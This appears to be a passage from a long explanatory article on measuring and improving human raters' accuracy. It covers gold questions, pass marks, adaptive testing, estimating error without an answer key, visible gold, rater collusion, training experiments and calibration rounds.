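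Appen removes raters whose score falls below the client's minimum, discards everything they did on the job and gives the items to other people. One of Toloka's example rules, from 2023, bans raters who have given at least three control answers and got fewer than 60% of their most recent ones (up to ten) right. Other employers retrain raters instead, as Alim and colleagues did with their Bangla speakers.

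Appen's raters can contest a test question they think is unfair. If the client then corrects the answer or disables the question, Appen recalculates the scores, and raters who were removed because of the question can go back to work.

### What a pass mark of 80% achieves

Suppose a rater gets each gold question right with probability p, and one answer has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting at least c right out of n is:

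P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from c to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from n. If the pass mark is 8 out of 10 and the rater is right 70% of the time, the chances of scoring 8, 9 and 10 are 23.3%, 12.1% and 2.8%, so this rater passes about 38% of the time.

| Rater's true accuracy | Chance of 8 or more out of 10 | Chance of 32 or more out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
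| 70% | 38% | 11% |
| 80% | 68% | 59% |
| 90% | 93% | 98% |

Suppose that of 100 applicants, 50 are good raters who are right 90% of the time and 50 are bad raters who are right 70% of the time. About 46 good raters and 19 bad ones pass the ten-question test, so 29% of those admitted are bad. With the longer test, 49 good raters and about 6 bad ones pass, which lowers the bad share to 10%. Neither test can reliably classify a rater whose true accuracy is exactly 80%, and adding questions would not help, because 80% is the pass mark.

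An employer who can't afford the longer test could raise the pass mark to 9 out of 10. Only 15% of the bad raters would then pass, but the pass rate for the good ones would fall to 74%. Changing the pass mark reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, and reducing both takes more gold questions.

The longer test uses 4,000 answers instead of 1,000. Raters' pay may be the smallest part of that burden. Toloka's manual suggests paying $0.03 for the exam of ten, or nothing, though it says an unpaid exam might be unfair if it takes a long time. The larger burdens are the expert time needed to write reliable answers and, during live work, the time raters could have spent judging real items.

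Good raters are also likely to fail eventually if they are tested repeatedly. Someone who is right 90% of the time fails a ten-question test about 7% of the time, so the chance of failing at least one of ten separate tests is 52%. Toloka's 60% rule is more lenient, but it applies after only three answers, and about 6% of such raters would still be banned before finishing their tenth control task. The most severe example is in Toloka's programming documentation, on the page *GoldenSetIncorrectAnswersRate*. The page's sample code, which clients do copy, rejects all of a rater's work if two of five answers are wrong. On their first five control tasks, this would happen to 8% of raters who are 90% accurate and 26% of raters who are 80% accurate.

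### Testing until the result is clear

A fixed test of 40 questions continues even if the rater gets the first six wrong. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

A likelihood ratio can distinguish raters who are right 90% of the time from those who are right 70% of the time. The ratio starts at 1. Each right answer to a gold question multiplies it by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.1/0.3, or a third. The rater passes if the ratio reaches 19 and fails if it falls to 1/19. These limits keep the chance of failing a 90% rater and the chance of passing a 70% rater to about 5% each.

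A rater can pass by getting twelve answers right in a row, or fail by getting three wrong in a row. The test takes an average of 23 questions for a good rater and 17 for a bad one, according to the standard approximation, which gives slightly low figures. A fixed-length test would need about 40 questions, with a pass mark of 33, to be as accurate. In *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing*, Li, Chen and colleagues use the same idea to decide when to stop collecting ratings for an item and which rater to ask next.

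*Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2016) extends adaptive testing to a rater's entire employment. The software estimates how likely a rater is to be skilful and still making an effort, then chooses whether to give the rater a gold question, assign real work or hire a replacement. In simulations, it tested raters when they started. After that, about one question in six was gold, with extra gold questions after a mistake.

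They also replayed answers that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace had given when matching names in sentences to Wikipedia articles. On one dataset, the adaptive method produced 2,656 labels that were 90.8% accurate. A single test of seven gold questions at the start produced 2,895 labels at 87.5% accuracy, and no testing produced 3,857 at 79.8%. On another dataset, where the weaker raters tended to leave early on their own, adaptive testing beat the single test by only 0.9 percentage points.

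Bragg and colleagues report the first result as a 111% increase in "reward", but that figure depends on their scoring, in which one wrong label cancelled nearly six right ones. The 3.3-point gain in accuracy, with 8% fewer labels, is easier to interpret.

### How many control questions are enough

The best-known answer to this question is a square-root rule from *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 2013), which studies raters who estimate numbers, such as prices. Each rater has a personal bias, which makes all their estimates too high or too low by some amount, plus random noise. The organisation measures the bias on k control questions and subtracts it from the rater's other answers.

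If each rater answers ℓ questions in total, more control questions mean a better estimate of the bias but fewer ratings of real items. The average squared error of the final estimates is proportional to:

(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

The error is smallest when k, the number of control questions, is roughly √ℓ, where ℓ is the number of questions each rater answers. For raters who answer 100 questions each, the exact optimum is 9. Using one control question would make the error 65% larger, and using 30 would make it 21% larger. If raters also differ in how noisy they are, the optimum rises to about 15.

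The rule worked well on 386 people's forecasts of American football games. For 155 students' price estimates, it recommended slightly too few control questions, but this reduced accuracy only slightly.

A more complex method estimates the raters' biases and the true answers together, using the ordinary items as well as the controls. It needs about ℓ/√N control questions per rater, where ℓ is the number of answers per rater and N is the number of real items. With 100 answers per rater and 2,500 items, that is 2. But Liu, Steyvers and Ihler also tested the method on simulated raters who were biased, deliberately using a model that ignored bias. In that test, it needed almost half of all the questions to be controls, and still did worse than the simpler method.

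The square-root rule assumes that the organisation keeps every rater and corrects their answers, so it doesn't show that nine questions are enough to decide whom to dismiss. Selecting raters is harder, because a high score on a few questions may be luck. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) describes a selection method that allows for this uncertainty. In a simulation with 31 raters and ten control questions each, the method chose fewer than ten raters, and their combined answers were better than those of a larger group that used up the whole budget.

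Raters can also adapt to the test. Suppose a job has 1,000 gold questions and a pass mark of 80%. A rater capable of 90% accuracy could relax to 83% and still pass more than 99% of the time. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse a bonus scheme with raters who reason like this. For a rater whose effort is fixed, the uncertainty about who gets the bonus falls exponentially as the number of gold questions, n, grows. For one who adjusts, it falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), because the rater's best choice moves closer to the pass mark as the test becomes more precise. The proof requires raters to know the rules and weigh pay against effort exactly, which is a lot to ask of anyone, but the incentive it describes is real. (Some raters go further and try to work out which items are gold.)

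### Wrong answers and easy questions

If a fraction g of the gold answers to yes/no questions are wrong, and the rater's own mistakes are unrelated to them, the rater's expected score is:

p(1 − g) + (1 − p)g

With one gold answer in ten wrong, a rater who is right 90% of the time can expect to score 82%. The rater's chance of passing a 10-question test that requires 8 correct answers falls from 93% to 74%, and the chance of passing the 40-question test falls from 98% to 71%. Adding questions makes the score more precise, but it still measures agreement with the flawed gold answers rather than the rater's accuracy.

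Such errors can be easy to spot. In an example from Appen, the company marked a test question for review because so many raters had missed it. Every rater had chosen "Negative". The client still has to work out whether the stored answer is wrong or the raters have all misread the instructions. If the answer is right, Appen advises clarifying the instructions.

Questions that are too easy cause the opposite mistake. If a rater gets 95% of the gold right but only 70% of the real work, the ten-question test will pass that rater 99% of the time. The usual ways of finding reliable gold questions also produce easy ones. For example, SemStyle added items on which three raters had agreed, and these were probably the more obvious ones.

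Liu, Cai and colleagues choose gold questions for raters who compare two AI answers. They take the comparisons on which a reward model (a model trained on human ratings to score outputs) is most certain. Certainty is useful because a question that divides careful people equally can't be used to tell who is careful. On most of the six datasets, the model's choice matched the human raters' choice on over 90% of these comparisons. In an experiment with 90 raters, gold questions chosen this way separated more accurate raters from less accurate ones by a wider gap than obvious checks such as "Please select the first option" did.

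Easy gold questions can identify raters who aren't paying attention, but they are much weaker evidence of how well attentive raters judge close cases. To measure accuracy on the real work, an organisation would have to draw gold questions at random from that work and pay experts to settle the hard items, some of which won't have an answer that everyone accepts.

### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement is cheaper to measure than accuracy, because it needs only two raters and no gold. Under strong assumptions, one can be calculated from the other. Suppose two raters answer yes/no questions, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is:

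a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives:

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If they agree on 80% of items, each is right about 89% of the time. The earlier example of two raters who agreed on 85% of articles, and could each have been right about 92% of the time, came from the same formula.

The equation has a second solution, in which both raters are right only 11% of the time. Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014) that two people who always give the wrong answer to a yes/no question agree perfectly. Ruling out the second solution requires some outside reason to believe that the raters are better than chance. The formula also assumes that the raters are equally skilled. A perfect rater and one who is right 80% of the time would also agree on 80% of items, and the agreement rate couldn't show which was the perfect one.

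With more than two categories, two raters who are both wrong may still disagree. Lehner (2014), in *Testing the accuracy of automated classification systems using only expert ratings*, assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the other categories. For N categories and raters with accuracy p, agreement is p² + (1 − p)²/(N − 1). In his example, four raters use four categories and agree in a third of their pairwise comparisons. Kappa is 0.11, which most projects would consider a failure, but the implied accuracy is 50%, twice what guessing would achieve.

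This reasoning is weakest when raters make the same mistake. David Goldberg of eBay gives the example of raters deciding whether a photo contains a pet. Most of them assume that a chicken can't be a pet, so they mislabel a picture of a child playing with chickens in the garden.

Suppose both raters always get the same items wrong, a fraction s of the total, and make independent errors on the rest. If they agree on 80% of all items and s is 10%, their accuracy is about 79%, ten points lower than the simple formula implies. If s is 20%, it is 68%. The agreement rate is 80% in every case, so the employer can't use it to detect the shared errors.

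Gold questions can expose an error that raters share if whoever wrote the answers doesn't share it. In the price estimates that Liu, Steyvers and Ihler used, comparing the guesses with shop prices showed that all 155 students tended to guess too low. Averaging the guesses would have preserved this error, and measuring agreement between students wouldn't have revealed it.

### Correcting a rate for known errors

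Once gold has shown how often raters make each kind of mistake, an organisation can correct a percentage based on their ratings. Let p be the true share of yes items, q₁ the probability that raters recognise a yes, and q₀ the probability that they recognise a no. The share they report, r, includes the yes items they recognise and the no items they mistake for yes:

r = p q₁ + (1 − p)(1 − q₀)

Rearranged, this gives the correction:

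p = (r + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

In *A Surprising Pitfall of Human Judgement and How to Correct It*, Goldberg supposes that 70% of 1,000 images contain a pet. Raters correctly label 90% of the images with a pet and 95% of those without one. On average they report pets in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 64.5%, of images. The usual margin of error for 1,000 images is about 3 points either way, so the range around 64.5% excludes the true figure. Correcting for the raters' error rates gives (0.645 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.95 − 1), which is 70%.

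The corrected figure is less precise. If the error rates come from 200 gold images with pets and 200 without, the margin grows to about 5 points. It grows much faster as raters approach random guessing, because q₁ + q₀ − 1 approaches zero. The correction applies only to the total, so it can't show which images the raters got wrong. And if the gold images are easier than the real ones, the estimated error rates will be too low and the correction too small.

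Rater error also makes differences between systems look smaller. With Goldberg's error rates, a real improvement of 10 points would appear as 8.5 if raters make mistakes at the same rates on both systems.

### Estimating accuracy without gold

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each rater's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. The problem came from medicine, where several doctors might record different answers from the same patient.

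Their method alternates between two estimates. It uses the raters' answers to guess the truth, uses that guess to measure the raters, and then guesses the truth again, giving each rater's answer the weight it has earned. One round can be done by hand. Suppose three raters, A, B and C, say whether each of ten articles is useful:

| Number of articles | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
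| 3 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 1 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Start by treating the majority answers as correct, so that four articles are useful and six aren't. The raters' records are then:

| Rater | Said yes to useful articles | Said yes to other articles |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| C | 4 of 4 | 1 of 6 |

In the last row of the first table, B and C outvoted A. If that article is useful, A was wrong, which happens with a quarter of useful articles, and B and C were right, as they always are with useful articles. Multiplying these rates by the share of useful articles gives 0.4 × 1/4 × 1 × 1, or 0.100. If the article isn't useful, A was right, as A always is with such articles, and B and C were wrong, which happens 2 times in 6 for B and 1 time in 6 for C. That gives 0.6 × 1 × 2/6 × 1/6, or 0.033. The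 probability that the article is useful is therefore 0.100 / (0.100 + 0.033), or 75%. The answers for the other nine articles don't change.

In the next round, this article counts as three quarters useful and one quarter not, which makes A's record look better and B's and C's look worse. The probability that the article is useful falls to 62.5%. After many more rounds it settles at one third, so the method's answer is "not useful", even though B and C, the majority, said yes. This happens because B and C have each said yes to other articles when nobody else did, and A never has.

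Ten articles are far too few to trust this result. The zeros in the table are also a problem because they imply that some mistakes are impossible. Passonneau and Carpenter avoid them by adding a small fraction to every count. They used the method on labels from up to 25 crowd workers for the meanings of 45 English words. It labeled most examples with high certainty, including examples of words on which trained raters had agreed poorly, and cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. But how far that certainty can be trusted depends on the model's assumptions.

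The method assumes that every item has one correct answer and that raters err independently of each other on items with the same correct answer. It also assumes that each rater's error rates are constant over time and the same for all items with the same correct answer. It needs a further assumption, or outside evidence, that raters are mostly right, because swapping yes and no throughout would fit the data equally well. Two raters provide too little information to estimate separate error rates for each. Three raters answering yes or no provide exactly enough, so the data can't be used to test the assumptions.

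The assumption that all items are equally hard is clearly unrealistic. Hard items also lead several raters to make errors at once, which breaks the assumption that raters make errors independently. *Whose Vote Should Count More* describes a model that estimates each image's difficulty and each rater's skill. The model beat majority voting on both simulated and real data.

Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, keep Dawid and Skene's separate error rates for yes and no items and add three properties of the item. These are its difficulty β, how sharply it separates strong raters from weak ones, δ, and the chance λ of guessing it correctly. For a rater of ability α, the probability of a right answer is:

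λ + (1 − λ) / (1 + exp(−δ(α − β)))

If guessing plays no part and δ is 1, a rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item of difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 2 and 27% at difficulty 3. (Examination boards, which work with marks instead of categories, have related models that estimate each marker's severity.)

One dataset that Han and colleagues used contains thousands of dental X-rays, each judged by the same five dentists. The dentists agreed surprisingly little about which teeth showed signs of decay, and some reported far more of it than others. A model can use those differences to estimate who tends to over-report and which X-rays are difficult. But if all five dentists miss decay in the same tooth, the model will almost certainly classify it as healthy. Correcting that error requires an answer from another source, such as an examination of the tooth itself.

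## Experiments with gold questions, training and feedback

Raters who see the right answer after each mistake may improve, or may learn something the employer didn't mean to teach. The formulas for gold questions leave out these effects because they treat a rater's accuracy as a fixed number that the employer has to estimate. Researchers have tested for the effects by giving groups of raters different gold questions, feedback or training and comparing their later work.

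### How training questions change later answers

Raters can learn from training questions how often each answer is right, whether or not anyone intends it. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) studied this in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* with 255 people on Mechanical Turk, of whom 116 passed the training. The raters sorted results from an online shop's search engine into Matching, Not Matching, Off Topic and Spam. For the query "iphone", the phone itself was Matching, and a phone case was Not Matching because it was related but wasn't what the shopper most likely wanted.

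Le and colleagues randomly divided the raters into five groups that had the same instructions, pay and test items, and differed only in their training questions. The shop's experts had already judged the test items and found about 83% to be Not Matching. Each rater had to get through 20 training questions, then saw five more for every 20 real items, and received an explanation after each mistake.

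| Training answers that were Not Matching | Average rater's accuracy on the test items | Not Matching test items labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% | 70.4% |
| 23% | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| 47% | 74.9% | 77.4% |
| 56% | 76.3% | 80.0% |
| 84% | 79.0% | 82.8% |

Raters were more accurate when the training answers were closer to the real mix. This is weak evidence for copying the real mix, because someone who chose Not Matching every time would have scored 82.7%, higher than the average in every group. The last group probably learned, in part, just to give the common answer.

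Skewed training answers also made the majority votes less accurate. Five raters judged each result, and their vote was most accurate, at 87.7%, in the group whose training answers were split almost evenly between Matching and Not Matching. In the group trained on 84% Not Matching, it was 85% accurate. Voting added almost 13 points to the average rater's accuracy in the balanced group but only 6 in the skewed one, because voting can't correct a lean towards Not Matching that the raters share.

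Those two votes differ by less than three points, only 25 and 17 raters in the two groups passed the training, and Le and colleagues don't test whether chance could explain the difference. The steady rise in individual accuracy is harder to attribute to chance, since five groups would fall into exactly that order by luck only once in 120 tries. A skewed training set does the most harm when an employer wants to catch rare bad results, because raters learn not to expect them.

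### Visible gold

Le and colleagues used visible gold, which means that raters found out when they got a gold question wrong, as they do on Appen. Raters never find this out when the gold is hidden.

In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues at Amazon compared visible gold with several other ways of improving work on Mechanical Turk. They asked raters to draw a box around every face in 140 photographs, which had between 1 and 14 faces each. The score for each face was the area shared by the rater's box and the correct box, as a percentage of the total area the two boxes covered, so a perfect box scored 100 and a missed face scored 0. Without any of these measures to improve their work, raters averaged 73.7, and they did worse on photographs with more faces.

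| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.7 |
| Pay in proportion to the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Low basic pay, with a bonus for each face marked correctly | 59.5 |
| Small tasks, after other raters had located the faces | 71.7 |
| Small tasks, with faces located from the answer key | 67.5 |
| Several raters in turn adding to the same photograph | 55.6 |
| Visible gold, one photograph in five | 75.5 |
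| Improved visible gold | 79.3 |

Every method except visible gold scored below the baseline, although the difference was not significant for the small tasks that relied on other raters. The bonus may have failed because raters were guaranteed only a few cents and weren't willing to do extra work for money they might not receive.

After each visible gold question, raters saw the correct boxes on top of their own, a count of the faces they had missed, and a score for each box. The team also warned them that they could lose future work if they scored poorly. Putting all the gold questions at the start gave the same average of 75.5, and a schedule that began with frequent checks and thinned out to one item in twenty gave almost the same (75.7). But when the gold questions came only at the start, quality fell as raters went on, as it did without any gold questions, whereas it held steady when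 the checks continued. If raters had simply learned a skill from the early questions, the improvement should have lasted, so some of the benefit probably came from knowing that the checks continued.

The improved version added a banner showing the rater's running accuracy, bonuses for good work, and an extra gold question after each failure. It also blocked raters who failed three in a row and had a low average. It scored 5.6 points above the baseline, a relative gain of 7.5%. These features were introduced together, so it isn't clear which of them mattered, and blocking the worst raters would raise the average even if nobody learned anything. Some raters also quit when they encountered the checks.

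Another weakness is that only 24 raters produced the baseline results, and the significance tests counted submissions instead of people, so a few unusually careless raters could have shifted the comparison. However, an earlier experiment by Ujwal Gadiraju and colleagues had a similar result. According to Hettiachchi and colleagues, training with visible gold questions in that experiment improved performance by 5% and reduced the time taken by 40% across four tasks, which included spotting spam and transcribing images.

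The Amazon team's experiment had no group with hidden gold, so it can't show that visible gold is better. A group that got the same warnings but no feedback would have shown how much of the gain came from learning and how much from being watched.

The choice between hidden and visible gold also depends on its purpose. With hidden gold, an employer can audit raters without changing how they work, and can reuse a question more safely if nobody learns that it was gold. Visible gold helps raters learn and lets them object to a wrong answer, as they can on Appen. However, an unnoticed wrong answer does more damage in visible gold, because it can teach all the raters the same mistake and so raise their agreement, whereas in hidden gold it lowers good raters' scores. An employer could use visible gold for teaching and keep a separate hidden set to check whether raters apply the lessons to new items.

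Finding faces is unusually well suited to feedback, because software can show raters exactly which face they missed. A rater told only that an essay deserved a 4 instead of a 3 learns much less about the mistake. The shopping task falls somewhere between the two. The shop's experts had to judge what most shoppers wanted, as Google's raters do, but they used only four broad categories, and many of the answers were probably obvious.

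### Raters who pool information

Hidden gold questions work only if raters can't recognise them. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, showed how a group of raters could identify gold questions. These questions are expensive, so employers reuse a small set, and many more raters see each one than see an ordinary item.

Suppose a job has 100 gold questions and 2,000 ordinary items, each of which needs three raters. If every rater answers ten gold questions in an entry quiz, then completes one page with nine ordinary items and one gold question, the job will take about 667 raters. Each gold question will appear about 73 times on average, while each ordinary item will appear three times. A rater working alone couldn't notice this difference, but raters could if they used shared software to pool what they had seen.

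To estimate the damage, Checco and colleagues took the logs of two real jobs, in which people had classified sentences from political texts, and simulated raters who made an effort only on items that the software flagged as probable gold. Once the software had enough data, these raters could finish the first job in as little as a fifth of the usual time. The second took them about half the usual time. Their average accuracy stayed above the 70% they needed to keep working, so the employer would have seen acceptable scores despite getting worthless answers to many of the real questions. The simulation assumed that every rater took part. If only one in ten had, the time saved would have been negligible.

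Real people behaved better than the simulated ones. In a separate experiment, 244 raters read customer reviews of shoes and clothes and decided whether each mentioned a size problem, a fit problem, or neither. One item in five was gold. One group worked as usual, another saw a mark on every gold question, and a third saw unreliable marks. Accurate marks raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, with no significant change in time spent per page. Unreliable marks made no difference.

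Checco and colleagues conclude that raters gave more time to the marked questions without neglecting the others. They report that accuracy on ordinary items jumped from 64% to 92% after the first three pages, but they have probably swapped the labels for ordinary and gold items. They had chosen harder items as gold, yet under the published labels the ordinary items were much harder for the group without marks. The reported averages for whole pages also fit much better with the labels reversed. If so, the big improvement was on the gold questions, and accuracy on ordinary items rose only from about 82% to 87% over the whole experiment, which matches the paper's description of a slight increase that wasn't statistically significant.

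So the raters don't seem to have cheated, though this is weak evidence about what others would do. They knew the employer had supplied the marks, and people who had built such a tool for themselves might use it differently.

None of the defences against colluding raters is both cheap and reliable. Raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would make collusion harder, but Checco and colleagues estimate that it would add 54% to the cost of the ratings. Showing the least-used gold questions first made no significant difference in their simulation. Keeping the same raters for longer helps, because each new rater takes an entry quiz that exposes more gold questions. An employer could also look for people who answer ordinary items at random or too quickly, but colluding raters could agree on a rule, such as always choosing the first option, and honest raters who work fast would come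 under suspicion.

The best defence would be a constant supply of new gold questions. In 2011, David Oleson and colleagues proposed a way to produce them, called programmatic gold. Software takes a small number of items with known answers and alters them to reproduce common errors. Suppose raters who check business listings tend to accept any phone number with the right area code. The software could take a correct listing and replace the phone number with a wrong one from the same area. The answer is certain because the software introduced the error, and the feedback can address the exact mistake the rater made.

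Programmatic gold can supply more gold questions without increasing costs, according to Hettiachchi and colleagues' summary of the 2011 study. But the new questions have to differ enough from one another. Checco and colleagues designed their system to recognise near-identical questions, so changing a few words wouldn't defeat it.

The method is most useful for errors that someone can plant. Software can put a false date into an AI answer, which certainly makes it worse. Software could also make the answer duller or less helpful, but a person would still have to decide whether it deserved a 3 or a 2.

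### Frame-of-reference training

Psychologists who study how managers rate employees have worked on this problem for decades. An employee's performance has no answer key, so the training has to begin by giving raters a shared standard. John Bernardin and Ronald Buckley proposed a method for this in 1981 that they called frame-of-reference training. In its usual form, a trainer explains each aspect of the job and describes what good and poor performance look like. The trainees watch someone at work, usually on video, and rate that person's performance. They then compare their ratings with those of experts and discuss the differences.

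*Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) describes three alternatives. Performance dimension training explains the aspects of the job and the rating scale. Behavioural observation training teaches raters to notice and remember what people did. Rater error training warns them about biases such as leniency. It reduces these biases but sometimes makes ratings less accurate, possibly because managers who have just been warned about leniency mark down employees who really are good.

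Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, found that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. David Woehr and Allen Huffcutt (1994) estimated an effect of 0.83 standard deviations. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included over four times as many studies and estimated an effect of 0.50. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater would be more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters by the first estimate and about 69% by the second.

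Accuracy in these studies means closeness to the experts' ratings, which can be measured in several ways. Roch and colleagues found that the training improved some of these measures more than others. One of the biggest gains was in how well raters ranked employees on each aspect of the job. Employers need accurate rankings to compare people, but if there is a pass mark, raters also have to get the level of their ratings right.

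Frame-of-reference training has several components, and many experiments tested them all together against a minimal control condition. *Rater training*, a paper in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, reports an experiment that separated the components and used a more demanding control group. Repeated practice ratings made raters more accurate, and feedback on the practice increased the gain. The explanatory content made raters agree with one another more, but it didn't make them more accurate than the control group, so measuring only agreement would have been misleading about which components improved accuracy.

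Rosales Sánchez and colleagues tested combinations of the four types of training on 85 students and 42 employees, who rated a fictitious office worker on video. The groups that had all four types came closest to the experts' ratings of how well the worker did the main tasks of the job. For helpfulness towards colleagues and the organisation, the full programme made the employees' ratings more accurate, but not the students'. The student groups had only 15 to 19 people each and assignment was not random, so these differences are weak evidence at best.

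### Instructions and examples

Frame-of-reference training takes time, but raters can't always learn the standard just by reading about it. In *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of people who handle search dogs, a written list of benchmarks for each point on the scale wasn't enough for some of the raters.

Examples may do better. Davis (2014) studied experienced teachers who scored a test of spoken English. Before they had any training or saw the scoring rules, the teachers were already about as consistent as raters of language tests in actual use, apparently because they had heard some example responses. Training then increased their agreement with one another and with the reference scores. Further experience had little effect on how they scored.

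A larger experiment, reported in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), compared three ways of training people to distinguish human writing from text by GPT-3, a 2020 AI model far weaker than today's. Earlier participants, who had no training, couldn't tell them apart. The 1,170 new participants first received detailed instructions, annotated examples or pairs of texts to compare, with 130 people for each combination of training method and type of text. Accuracy reached at most 55%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the improvement wasn't significant across the three types of text.

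Training barely helped in that experiment, even though every text had one right answer, probably because the trainers had no reliable sign of machine writing to point to. Examples can teach raters a distinction only if experts can already make it.

### Examiners who judge quality

Examining clinical skills is closer to rating essays or AI answers. An examiner watches a medical student carry out a consultation or a physical examination and judges how well the student did. The "correct" score is the one a panel of experts agreed on. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, reviewed 20 studies of training for these examiners and found inconsistent results.

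The largest experiment was a randomised trial by Peter Yeates and colleagues, published in 2026, with 171 examiners from 12 medical schools. The trained group spent 35 minutes watching an excellent consultation and a borderline one, learning what scores the experts had given and why, and discussing them. Both groups then scored two new performances, one good and one borderline. Training had no effect on overall accuracy, the trial's main outcome, but it made scores for the borderline performance more accurate and reduced the spread among examiners whose scores were far from everyone else's.

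Those benefits were secondary outcomes, and a trial that tests several of these is more likely to find an effect by chance. The benefits are still plausible, because most people can recognise an excellent consultation without help, but examiners can disagree about whether a borderline student should pass.

The smaller trials in the review had mixed results:

| Trial | Raters and training | Result |
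|---|---|---|
| Newble, 1980 | 18 examiners, with up to two and a half hours of training or none | No significant improvement in agreement two months later |
| Weitz, 2014 | 21 doctors, with a 90-minute workshop or none | No measurable effect on accuracy, but trained doctors were harsher |
| Watari, 2023 | 36 physiotherapists, with two 90-minute online discussions or only an explanation of the scoring chart | More accurate afterwards and a month later, except for those who were accurate to begin with |

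Trials of this size are too small to rule out a moderate benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.50, the later of the two meta-analytic estimates, a simple trial needs about 64 raters in each group. A trial of 44 surgeons, described in an earlier review, *Rater Training in Medical Education*, was also too small. Surgeons who took a long version of frame-of-reference training matched the experts' scores 88% of the time, compared with 80% for those who took a short version. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but eight percentage points could be worth having if the difference was real. The Yeates trial is stronger evidence against a moderate benefit, because it was large enough to have a good chance of detecting one. However, its training was short, and each examiner scored only two performances afterwards.

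Interviews with 16 examiners in a related study by Thampy and colleagues suggest why feedback on quality doesn't always work. Some examiners adjusted to the experts' score, while others dismissed it, particularly when they found the justification unconvincing. Feedback is harder to dispute when a rater has missed a face that is visible in a photograph. Examiners also thought less hard about a performance when they knew the experts' score before watching it, which is a reason to have raters commit to their own score first.

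### Raters of AI outputs

Recent papers on AI outputs describe how researchers trained their raters but don't test the training itself, so its effect is unknown. *MENLO* (2025), which studies whether AI answers in 47 languages sound as though a native speaker wrote them, required raters to match 80% of the researchers' own answers on practice tests, and those who fell short trained again. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), which evaluates AI feedback on fiction, reports that raters needed a tutorial and a quiz, and that the researchers still had to replace about 360 responses after later checks. In *MultiWorldBench* (2026), raters of AI-generated video completed 30 practice items and reviewed their mistakes before starting.

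Liu and colleagues studied how to choose gold questions in an experiment with people who compared AI answers. They didn't test whether feedback makes raters more accurate.

The results from other fields probably apply best to the parts of an AI answer that someone can check. If a rater misses a false date or a broken instruction, visible gold can point it out, much as the Amazon team's software pointed out a missed face. Judging overall quality is closer to what the medical examiners did. They weighed several merits at once against a standard set by experts, and in the largest trial the gain appeared only near the pass mark. An AI company could run a similar trial by randomly assigning half of its raters to receive feedback, then testing all of them on new answers that experts had already scored. The test would need plenty of middling answers, because one made up of excellent and terrible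 answers could easily miss the benefit.

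## Calibration rounds and guideline revision, before and after

Most organisations hold calibration rounds rather than run randomised trials on their own raters, and they adopt the revised guidelines if agreement rises after the raters meet. But agreement could have risen for reasons unrelated to the guidelines.

### Running a round

The organiser first has to choose the items. Boudoua and colleagues recommend that their 40 to 50 articles be representative of the whole collection. A representative sample shows how often raters will disagree in ordinary work, but it may contain very few of the borderline cases that expose a vague rule. The organiser can add a batch of hard items, as long as its results are kept separate from those of the representative sample. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, similarly advises buyers of AI systems to ask for separate test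 results on routine and difficult requests.

Fifty items will usually reveal the worst ambiguities, but they are too few to measure agreement precisely. If two raters agree on 40 of the 50, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points.

Raters score every item independently and write down their reasons. The organiser then compares the scores one criterion at a time. Suppose raters score AI answers for accuracy, tone and concision, and pairs of raters agree on 90%, 85% and 50% of the answers respectively. Pooled agreement is 75%, which hides the fact that most of the disagreement is about concision. A confusion matrix shows which scores raters mix up by counting, for example, how often one rater gave a 2 and another gave a 3.

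In the discussion, the raters need to find out why their scores differed, because the remedy depends on the cause. If a rater missed a date, Tallam advises correcting the score. If the rubric (the written scoring criteria) left something out, the organisation should fix it and recheck earlier batches. Sometimes the item lacks the context anyone would need to judge it. Some disputes are about policy, such as whether a customer service bot should offer a refund immediately or suggest troubleshooting first. Tallam thinks the institution should settle those, rather than a majority of contracted raters.

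A revision can add a rule or an example, merge two categories, or create a new category. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) recommends dividing the project into batches and making revisions only between them, so that all the labels in a batch follow the same version of the rules. Batches can get bigger once the rules are stable.

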